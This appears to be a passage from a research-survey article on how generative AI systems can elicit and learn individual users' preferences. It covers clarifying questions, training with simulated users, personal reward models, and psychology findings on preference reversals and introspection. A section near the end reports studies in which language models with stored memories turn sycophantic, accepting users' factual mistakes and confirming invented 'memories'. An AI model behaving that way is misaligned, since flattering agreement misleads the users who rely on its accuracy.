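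But interviews can produce too many requirements. People sometimes answered questions they didn't feel strongly about, and the system could then apply those answers to every post. Some people found their interview feeds repetitive. One person who wanted posts about *Star Wars* got some that seemed unrelated to it, perhaps because so few posts met the other requirements. These problems arose even though the system asked people to mark each preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

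These feeds selected from at most 20,000 existing posts, whereas a generator can make something new to meet an unusual combination of requirements, so a lack of suitable posts would be less of a problem for the advertiser. But asking a question can make things worse if the system treats a tentative answer as a firm requirement. For example, the advertiser might answer a question about napkins with "blue, I suppose", and the system might then put blue napkins in every picture in the catalogue.

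### Why do models guess instead of asking?

Although interviews can help, most models hardly ever ask for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each asked a question in response to at most 11% of the incomplete requests, and bigger models were no more likely to ask than smaller ones.

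Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to ask for clarification because they don't detect what is missing. They used questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most of the ten models said yes to 60–80% of them. When given the same questions to answer, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time, and even less often when also given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

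The gap between 60–80% and 5% probably overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Some of their correct answers may have come from a general tendency to say yes. The ten models were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, a model that calls a question ambiguous and then answers it without comment isn't using that assessment when it responds.

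Su and Cardie blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that annotators prefer. An annotator comparing a full answer with a question may well find the full answer more helpful. The annotator usually didn't write the prompt, so they have no unstated preferences that the answer could fail to meet. The person who wrote the prompt might judge the two responses differently.

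More thinking doesn't seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before responding, asked fewer clarifying questions when they were allowed to reason for longer.

### Can training teach a model what to ask?

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions before making a picture. The difficulty is that a training program normally has no way to measure what the user left out. They got round this by starting with complete descriptions and hiding parts of them:

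1. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and had a language model split each one into at least 20 details.
2. They hid between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. One request described a yellow caution sign but left out the horse and buggy on it.
3. The assistant asked questions, and a simulated user answered them. This was another language model that had the full description, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.
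4. The assistant wrote a new description, and a judge model checked how many of the hidden details it contained. That share was the reward.

The assistant had 32 conversations about each request in a round of training. Training then made the assistant's choices more likely if they came from conversations with above-average reward, and less likely otherwise. Details that the assistant could guess from the request would tend to appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so the differences in reward came largely from the questions it asked.

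Rewarding whole conversations also avoids the myopia that Boutilier described. Each question's value is the improvement in utility it brings, and these improvements add up to the total change in utility over the conversation. A question that improves nothing immediately can still earn credit if it leads to a better question later.

On new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one recovered 78.2%, though both asked the same number of questions. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had taught the assistant to ask better questions rather than guess better.

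However, the reward counted every hidden detail equally, and the importance scores used to hide the details came from a language model rather than someone with a particular use in mind. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can learn to find missing details, but not that it can learn which ones matter to the advertiser and which to the cookbook editor.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a person saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered up to 15 questions. They could stop whenever they liked, and they saw the generated picture only after the questions ended.

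| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains are changes in an automatic similarity score with a maximum of 1. The questions improved the picture nearly twice as much with the trained assistant, but both improvements were small. The median first prompt was 74 words long, so these prompts may have left less to find out than a typical request does. No one checked whether people could see the difference.

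The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and people's answers to them were about 17 words longer. The untrained assistant tended to ask about one thing, such as the colour of some lanterns, while the trained one was more likely to ask what the background should include, which can bring out several details at once. Long answers are no burden to simulated users, and the reward didn't penalize asking for them.

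People may have answered fewer questions because they felt they had conveyed enough, as Pranav M R and colleagues suggest, but longer questions may also have tired them sooner. Some of the time they saved may have been waiting time, since the trained assistant generated less than half as much text, most of it reasoning that people never saw.

### Can training teach a model when to ask?

In the study with people, the person decided when to stop the questions. When the trained assistants decided in simulation, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average than when they asked one question per hidden detail. This isn't surprising, because they had never chosen the number of questions during training.

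Zhang and colleagues trained a model on this decision too. Before training, they mapped out many possible conversations for each incomplete request. A language model with access to the missing information suggested questions at each point, and a simulated user answered them. The researchers scored each question on what it revealed immediately and how well the conversations that followed it turned out. The model then learned to favour the higher-scoring questions at each point. Unlike Pranav M R and colleagues, they didn't need to run a simulated user during training.

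The table shows how often one model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question in response to three kinds of request:

| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Encouragement alone made the model ask more questions, but it asked about complete requests roughly as often as incomplete ones. The trained model distinguished the two well, and its final answers also covered more of what the user wanted.

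It was less successful outside its own benchmark. On ambiguous questions like the one about Annie, drawn from another collection, it asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1% before training. Its own benchmark also treats asking as the right response to every incomplete request, but by the value-of-information formula, a good guess would sometimes be better, particularly if the user can easily correct it. Unlike Pranav M R and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not test their model with people.

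### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

Training a model to ask questions can take a huge number of conversations. Pranav M R and colleagues used about 150,000, with simulated users because hiring people would have been very expensive. The drawback is that the model learns to question the simulated user rather than a real person.

A model trained with a poor simulated user can learn to ask fewer questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a model with three simulated users. The model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests when GPT-4o had played the user in training, and on 86% when a much smaller model had played it. With an even smaller model as the user, the figure fell to 46%, probably because that simulated user often gave answers that didn't fit its hidden goal, so even good questions earned little reward.

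Even a competent simulated user can be too helpful. Zhang and colleagues point out that theirs always cooperated, whereas real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, so they regard their results as a likely upper bound. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant with impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any time. It did slightly worse than an assistant trained with patient users, even when both faced impatient ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that, after being trained for people who describe their needs less completely, agents acted without asking for confirmation.

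Training simulated users on real conversations could make them more realistic. But *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that ordinary chat logs contain what people wrote but generally not why. If the advertiser stops replying, the log doesn't show whether they were satisfied, bored or called away. *MIMESIS* tries to fill this gap by also training its simulated users on people's reports of their thoughts.

The simulated users in the two training studies also had a fixed goal from the start. Even the 76 people who recreated photographs could look at their target whenever the assistant asked about it. But the advertiser may not have decided what should be in the background when a system asks, and the system's suggestions could influence their answer.

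## How can one person's taste be learned from little data?

Answering questions takes effort every time the advertiser wants a picture. A system that already modeled their taste could skip many of the questions. But critics object that the usual reward model may not match any one person's taste, because it is fitted to everyone.

The objection gets more serious the harder a system optimizes. Suppose that a shared reward model's scores and the advertiser's utilities both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4, about what Maerten and colleagues found between the best shared model and individuals' ratings. If the system makes ten pictures and shows the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the advertiser's utility for the picture will on average be only 0.4 times as far above its mean, or 0.6. With 10,000 pictures, the top score is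 about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the advertiser's utility is about 1.5. So choosing from 10,000 pictures with the shared model does about as much for the advertiser as choosing from ten with a perfect model of their taste.

That is still much better than a random picture, but the gap between what the advertiser gets and what they could have had grows from 0.9 to 2.3 standard deviations. Careless ratings probably make the measured correlation lower than the true one.

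### How much do people disagree?

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) measured agreement about design by having 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens. All 20 had at least some training or experience in interface design. Two AI models had generated the screens from 100 descriptions, with four versions per description, and each pair showed two versions of the same screen.

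On average, two people chose the same screen in 62.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. That is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). People agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins and media players (54–57%).

These data also give a rough upper limit on how accurate any shared model could be. People's choices matched the majority's 66.9% of the time when their preference was slight and 77.7% when it was strong, or about 70% overall. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore be right about 70% of the time for these people. The remaining 30% is a mixture of personal taste and inconsistency. The true limit is slightly lower than 70%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

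At least some of the disagreement seems to be taste. Thirteen of the people later gave reasons for their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They kept their original choice 92.7% of the time, though being able to see it probably made them less likely to change it. Sometimes they wanted opposite things, such as a dark screen or a light one. At other times they cared about different things, such as readability or polish. How much each person favoured readability over polish was very consistent from one set of screens to another, with a typical correlation of 0.92. Their colour preferences were less consistent, at 0.53.

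How much readers agree about writing depends heavily on who they are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people to compare short passages by AI models and trained writers, all in the style of well-known authors. On a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, judgments of quality scored 0.41 among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 0.08 among the 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI models worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the others preferred the AI ones. The score of 0.08 could reflect very varied tastes or careless reading.

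In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers, using ratings of 1,471 stories from five earlier studies. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story develops its themes and emotions. This may explain why some studies find that people prefer AI stories and others find the reverse. However, the experts and non-experts had rated different collections of stories, which may account for part of the difference between the groups.

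A shared reward model can also fail because it misses preferences that people share. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were similar in length and had no serious errors. In each pair, at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Standard reward models picked that text only 52.7% of the time. The best model that reasons before judging picked it 81.8% of the time in English, so the standard models had missed a lot of shared taste. For pairs like these, a better shared model might help more than a personal one.

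### How can a system represent someone's taste?

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each person. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) did this in *DesignPref*, using the same phone screens. A model trained on one designer's judgments predicted that designer's choices better than the same model trained on a pooled set 20 times larger. But each designer supplied 360 judgments for training, which would take about two hours at the study's pace.

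A system needs much less from each person if tastes vary in a few common ways. It can then learn a small set of reward functions that everyone shares, and find out only how much weight a person gives to each:

r_i(x) = w_i · φ(x)

Here x is an output, φ(x) is its list of scores on the shared functions, and w_i is person i's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

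Suppose one shared function measures how clearly a picture shows the furniture, and another measures how cosy it looks. The system starts with a weight of 1 on each. Picture A scores 0.9 for furniture and 0.2 for cosiness, and picture B scores 0.3 and 0.9. The rewards are 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the advertiser a 48% chance of preferring A. If they choose A, the system can update the weights with a simple rule:

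new w = old w + (1 − p) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

Here p is the probability that the system gave to the choice the person made, so surprising choices change the weights more. A's scores differ from B's by 0.6 and −0.7, and 1 − p is 0.52. The weight on furniture therefore rises by 0.31, and the weight on cosiness falls by 0.37. Next, the advertiser chooses picture C, which scores 0.8 and 0.3, over D, which scores 0.4 and 0.8:

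| Choices so far | Weight on furniture | Weight on cosiness | Predicted chance of preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48% |
| A over B | 1.31 | 0.63 | 59% |
| A over B, C over D | 1.49 | 0.41 | 65% |

The new weights apply to any picture that the shared functions can score, including ones that nobody has seen. Developers can learn these functions from data instead of choosing them in advance. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learned the functions and people's weights together from many people's comparisons. For each new person, they kept the functions fixed and fitted the weights to all of that person's choices so far, with a penalty on large weights.

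A system can instead keep a written profile, such as "likes plain rooms and wants to see how the furniture is made". The person can write it, or a language model can infer it from their choices. Inferring it is difficult because many profiles can fit the same choice. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, give the example of someone who asks what to eat and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". That person might like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or short answers.

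Balepur and colleagues gave language models pairs of answers and had them describe a person who might prefer each one, including the one most people had rejected. When another model read the profiles written by the best of these models, it picked the intended answer 91% of the time. That accuracy shows that the profiles gave coherent reasons for a choice, but not that anyone who made the choice had those reasons. A small model trained with such profiles adapted better to needs that eight people had described in their own words.

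A system can also store examples of someone's choices or work and retrieve the relevant ones for each request. This avoids deciding too early what the examples have in common, but a model may not be able to use them. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) retrieved ten items from each person's history. Adding these items directly to the input of standard reward models made the models' judgments worse, because they had not been trained on such histories.

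People can read and correct some of these representations more easily than others:

| Representation | What the person supplies | Can they read it? | How can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | Hundreds of judgments or more | No | By giving more judgments |
| Weights on shared functions | A handful to a few dozen comparisons | Only if the functions have clear meanings | By moving sliders or making more comparisons |
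| Written profile | A description, or past choices to infer one from | Yes | By editing the text |
| Stored examples | Past choices or work | Yes, but not the pattern a model sees in them | By adding or removing examples |

Recommender systems already use written profiles of their users. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that in most studies these profiles are about as accurate as other representations, and that their main intended benefit is that users can inspect them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) points out that users can also correct them, for example by deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films. Users would be frustrated if the system inferred the same dislike again a week later, so *CLEAR* (2026) gives a user's edits precedence over its own inferences.

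Weights can be readable too. In a very small study, *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) used six sliders to show three people their profiles of how they liked a system to elicit their preferences. All three broadly recognized themselves in their profiles and preferred the sliders to a detailed checklist. They also wanted a single profile that they could adjust for particular tasks. The advertiser might similarly keep one profile and turn down "cosy" for a range of office desks.

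### How much do personal reward models help?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. For each of 15 prompts, a volunteer chose between two answers, and the system used these choices to estimate that person's weights on the shared functions. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The shared functions came from simulated users, so better ones might have helped more. In simulations, a separate model for each person needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. Fifteen carefully chosen comparisons also worked better than 40 random ones.

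*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported a stronger result for predicting choices, using PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people from 75 countries. With about four examples from each new person, its model correctly predicted 71% of that person's other choices, compared with 61% for one model shared by everyone.

This gain disappeared when other researchers repeated the comparison. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), the same method predicted 63.1% of new people's choices in PRISM, slightly less than the shared model's 64.2%. Most other personal methods also did no better than the shared model. The study's own method did best, at 65.2%, only one percentage point above the shared model. It starts from weights that need little adjustment for most people, and its training emphasizes people whose choices are hard to predict. It isn't clear why the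 two studies got such different results for the same method. The later researchers had an interest in making the rival method look weak, but they claimed only a small gain for their own, which makes their overall results more believable.

Four examples may be too few. *One Adapts to Any* also tested the methods on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 50 comparisons from each new person. In that test, the method by Bose and colleagues beat the shared model by 0.8 points, and the new method beat it by 1.8. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise uses a few dozen comparisons to adapt to someone new.

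An average can hide people whose choices a model predicts badly. For the tenth of PRISM users whose choices were hardest to predict, even the best method was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of this is luck, because with so few test choices per person, accuracy would fall far below 50% for some people even if a model had learned their taste reasonably well.

Personalized RewardBench tests models on 2,830 pairs of answers, where one answer meets a particular person's criteria and the other violates them. No standard reward model or language model, given no information about the person, was right in more than 75.9% of pairs on any subject. These models may have beaten chance partly because many personal criteria are things most people want, and partly because the rejected answers were somewhat less helpful in general. Reward models designed for personalization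 scored only 49–68%, but they had little to learn from because the benchmark has just one question per person.

### Can a system borrow taste from earlier users?

The study of phone screens used a different method. Instead of fitting weights on reward functions, Peng and colleagues treated each new user as a mixture of the people who had already judged the screens:

1. The system starts by giving every earlier user the same weight.
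2. It picks the pair of screens whose answer should reveal most about which earlier users the new person resembles.
3. When the new person answers, it multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that this user would have given the same answer. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After up to eight answers, it can predict the person's choice between two new screens. It finds the 100 most similar pairs that the earlier users judged, and combines their answers, counting similar pairs and similar users more.

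For example, suppose two earlier users have equal weights, and one has an 80% chance of choosing the darker screen while the other has a 20% chance. If the new person chooses the darker screen, the first user then has four times the weight of the second. The new person never has to say that they like dark screens, and the system doesn't need a name for that taste.

To test the method, the researchers treated each of the 20 people in turn as new, and used the other 19 as the earlier users:

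| Method | Answers from the new person | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model for judging screens | 0 | 56.5% |
| Mixture of earlier users | 0 | 61.1% |
| Mixture of earlier users | 8 | 62.05% |
| Best competing method | 8 | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the person's answers | 8 | 56.8% |

Accuracy rose gradually as people answered more questions, but all eight answers together added only 0.93 percentage points. Most of the accuracy came from earlier users' judgments. The final 62% is still well below the roughly 70% that always predicting the majority's choice could achieve, so there is room to improve the shared part of the model as well as the personal part.

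The researchers tested whether the method led to screens people liked better. Twelve new users described their taste in a median of 28 words and compared eight pairs, which takes two or three minutes. GPT-5.2 read each description and made 16 versions of each of 20 new screens. For each screen, the mixture method and a language model that had read the description each picked one version. In blind comparisons, the mixture's picks won 60% of the time and the language model's won 51%. Unselected screens won 47.5% if GPT-5.2 had read the description and 41% if it hadn't.

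The advantage is clear, but it may not come from the eight comparisons. The mixture method also used judgments from 20 earlier people, which the language model didn't have. The test didn't include a version that weighted all earlier users equally, so it can't separate the new users' own taste from taste they shared with the earlier group. Since the eight answers added so little in the first test, shared taste may account for much of the advantage.

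### Learning from what people do anyway

People reveal their taste when they edit a system's output, even if they are never asked to compare options. If the advertiser rewrites a caption, the edit shows that they prefer the new version and gives an example of what they want. The size of the change suggests how far off the first version was. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) used the total amount of editing as its main measure of success, though GPT-4 simulated the user. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compared several ways of learning from edits and found that none was always best. A simple combination of them worked best in the two areas tested.

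A body of past work can reveal a lot about someone's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Before the training, expert readers strongly preferred human imitations to AI imitations written from a prompt. Afterward, they chose the AI passage about 74% of the time for its likeness to the author's style and 58% for quality. Training the model and generating a novel's length of text cost $81 for the typical author. But most people haven't published several books. The authors also didn't judge the results themselves, and matching what someone has written isn't quite the same as predicting what they would choose.

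*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) draws on a much wider range of behaviour. Its system takes in emails or screenshots and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score. Given a wedding invitation, it might write with high confidence that the user is going to a wedding, and with lower confidence that they need to rent a suit. The system revises these statements as it gets more data, and the user can edit or delete them.

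In one experiment, 18 people checked statements that the system had inferred from their recent email. On average, they rated 76% of the statements as accurate, and they rated all of those in which the system had the highest confidence as accurate. Five people then let an assistant built on the system watch their screens for five days, and two of them asked to keep it afterwards.

These results show that a system can learn many true things about people from their computers, but they may not help it choose a picture. As an earlier section described, people's general priorities hardly predicted which chatbot answers they would like. The most useful discoveries for the advertiser might be plain facts. If the system found an email saying that the firm no longer sells pine, for example, it wouldn't need to ask about the table's wood.

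### What can go wrong?

A system that monitors someone's screen captures a lot that is unrelated to their taste, including messages from people who never agreed to take part. Shaikh and colleagues tried to limit this with an automatic filter for information the user wouldn't expect the system to record. They designed the system so that it could run entirely on a user's device, but they ran its language model on secure servers. Eight comparisons between phone screens reveal much less about a person, so a small gain in accuracy from screenshots may not be worth the loss of privacy.

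Behaviour is also easy to misread. The advertiser might spend an hour looking at tablecloths because a customer asked about them, or leave a dull caption alone because it isn't worth fixing. If the system treats these actions as signs of taste, its mistakes will affect every later picture. Confidence scores help if the system acts only on statements with high scores. A profile the advertiser can read also helps, but only if they check it.

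Even a correct profile goes out of date. The system by Shaikh and colleagues gives each statement a decay factor, so that "is a PhD student" lasts longer than "is fixing a memory leak". It is harder to predict how long a taste will last, since the advertiser may like plain rooms for decades or only until the next catalogue. Peng and colleagues point out that a new model may also produce different screens for the same request, presenting people with different trade-offs even if their taste hasn't changed.

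A system with information about someone may also use it to flatter them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases where a model accepts a user's factual mistake, goes along with an exaggerated opinion or confirms a "memory" that it has no record of.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models with three memory systems, which extract information from past chats and store it. The models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they read the old chats directly, and the extraction step accounted for a substantial part of the increase. Perhaps a short note about what someone believes leaves out the doubts that came up in the conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles with more agreement with the user, but information about the user did not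 increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, so the problem doesn't seem inevitable.

A system should follow the advertiser's taste when they ask for a breakfast picture. But if they ask whether the picture will sell tables, their fondness for cosy kitchens is mostly irrelevant, and a useful answer would mention that the tablecloth hides the table.

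## Do people know what they want before they see it?

A stored profile of someone's taste is useful only if they still have that taste the next time they ask for something. On one view, they usually do. The advertiser already prefers pale wood to dark, and a question or comparison measures that preference with some error. On the other view, the advertiser often has no preference about the wood until someone asks. They then construct one from whatever comes to mind, so the question's wording and the options offered partly determine the answer.

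A system can correct its errors by asking more questions if the first view is right, but if the second is right, two sensible methods can keep giving different answers no matter how many times the system repeats them.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence for the second view comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

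| Bet | Possible results | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 gain |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 gain |

In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, one safe and one a long shot, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If choices and prices reflect the same utilities, someone who chooses the safe bet shouldn't ask a higher price for the long shot.

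The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. Careless mistakes can't explain this difference, because with choices split so evenly, mistakes should produce both kinds of reversal about equally often. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

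Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that because a price is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. For the long shot, they start at $16 and don't adjust far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment supports this explanation. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people gave it the higher price, but no more people chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

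The second experiment also shows that the size of the effect depends on the question. When people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, the two reversal rates moved closer together, to 51% and 27%. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third time, and the rates were 56% and 11%. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

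The effect isn't limited to students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports a weaker version in judgments about pairs of treatment programmes, one more effective but leaving a symptom, the other less effective but removing it. People chose between the programmes or rated them, and also filled in a number to make the two equal. Depending on the pair, 24–33% of people reversed their preference between these tasks in the predicted direction, and 13–22% reversed it in the other direction. Slightly more than half were consistent in every pair.

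Something similar may explain part of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons described earlier. It is also a reason to be careful about asking people how much money an improvement is worth, since naming an amount could change what they pay attention to.

### Do people know why they prefer something?

If two methods disagree, asking the person for their reasons may not resolve the disagreement. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe what caused their choice, so they give a cause that seems plausible. In its most famous example, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

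People can also attribute their reactions to something that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. But 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact, and students who had read the shorter version, when shown the missing passage, predicted that it would have done so. Both groups were probably relying on general beliefs about what moves readers. Similarly, the advertiser might think the morning light makes a picture cosy when they would have found the picture just as cosy without that light.

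Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. The stockings result also has other interpretations. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that a pair's position might make it look brighter. Someone who says "I chose the brightest pair" would then be giving their real reason, even though the pair wasn't actually brighter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the position is a cause of the decision process rather than part of it, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can observe the process.

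More direct tests have found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of people also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times the rate expected by chance.

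These were controlled settings, and a picture doesn't come with a list of attributes. Still, the advertiser can probably report fairly well whether the table matters more to them than the light. They are much less likely to notice that they chose the fourth picture because it came last.

### Can explaining a taste change it?

Asking people for reasons may also change what they prefer. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated strawberry jams, some after analysing why they liked or disliked each one. The students who analysed their reasons gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports a correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.11 for these students and 0.55 for the others. One explanation is that people give too much weight to qualities that are easy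 to name, such as chunkiness.

Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses. Giving reasons moved their choices away from expert opinion, and so did evaluating every attribute of every course. Evaluating every attribute seemed to moderate students' judgments, so they distinguished less between the options. A long form about a breakfast picture could likewise make the advertiser distinguish less between possible pictures.

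The jam result is weaker than its fame suggests. The MIT Press Reader notes that most students had to taste all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten some of what they tasted. Five students in an early version explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. A related theory, that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking, has done badly in replications. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option whether or not they deliberated.

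Experts are also an odd standard for personal taste. A student who likes sweeter jam than the experts isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude could be better informed than the original. A better test is whether people are happy with what they choose, and the same researchers found that giving reasons could make people less satisfied with their choice. That is another reason to record the advertiser's choice before asking for an explanation, as the study of synthetic speech did with its listeners.

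### Preferences that await the right option

In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued that psychologists had overstated how much people construct their preferences. He thinks people also have stable, inherent preferences that can lie dormant until the right option appears. His example was a pillow that attracted him as soon as he came across it. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift largely agree in *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008). In their example, a child who has never eaten chocolate can't have a preference for chocolate as such, but may already be disposed to like sweet food, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli at first taste.

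Kivetz and colleagues also agree that experimenters often design their studies to make preference construction as visible as possible. The bets are an example, because the two in each pair had almost equal average payoffs. If the long shot had offered $1,600, nearly everyone would presumably have both chosen it and priced it higher. Even the reversals depend on some stable preferences, such as wanting to win money rather than lose it.

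The two views can be combined. Kivetz and colleagues describe a formula in which an option's utility has a stable part and a part that depends on the other options:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here x is an option, S is the set of options on offer, v is the stable part of the utility, g is the effect of the set, and θ is the weight given to that effect. Suppose the advertiser gives a plain kitchen a stable utility of 0.7 and a moderately decorated one 0.6. The system then adds a lavishly decorated kitchen, which makes the moderate one look like a sensible compromise, so g is 0.3 for the moderate kitchen and 0 for the plain one. If θ is 0.2, the moderate kitchen scores 0.66 and the advertiser still chooses the plain one. If θ is 0.5, the moderate kitchen scores 0.75 and the advertiser chooses it instead. If the stable utilities were 0.9 and 0.3, the advertiser would choose the plain kitchen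 even with a θ of 1.

*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear and that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. Someone who constructs a preference from the same values in the same way will give the same answer each time. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether any particular choice came from a dormant preference. The pillow might have matched a taste Simonson had always had, or something about the shop might have made it appealing.

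Both views are probably right about different parts of what the advertiser wants. The advertiser wanted to sell tables before opening the image generator, and the way the options are arranged is unlikely to change that. But they may not have preferred blue napkins until the system prompted them to choose a color.

### Criteria that change during grading

People need criteria to grade generated content, but their criteria change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift.

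They observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The developer picks or writes criteria, and a language model writes several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

Nine developers who had built products with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They started with 100 outputs from a model that was supposed to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet, without extracting hashtags. Some began by writing or accepting criteria, and two began by grading a few outputs.

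Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other words, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns.

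All the developers had a criterion against hashtags, but two disagreed about how to apply it to a tweet containing "#Nike". One wanted the model to leave Nike out, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. A third began to reconsider the rule after seeing outputs of both kinds, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

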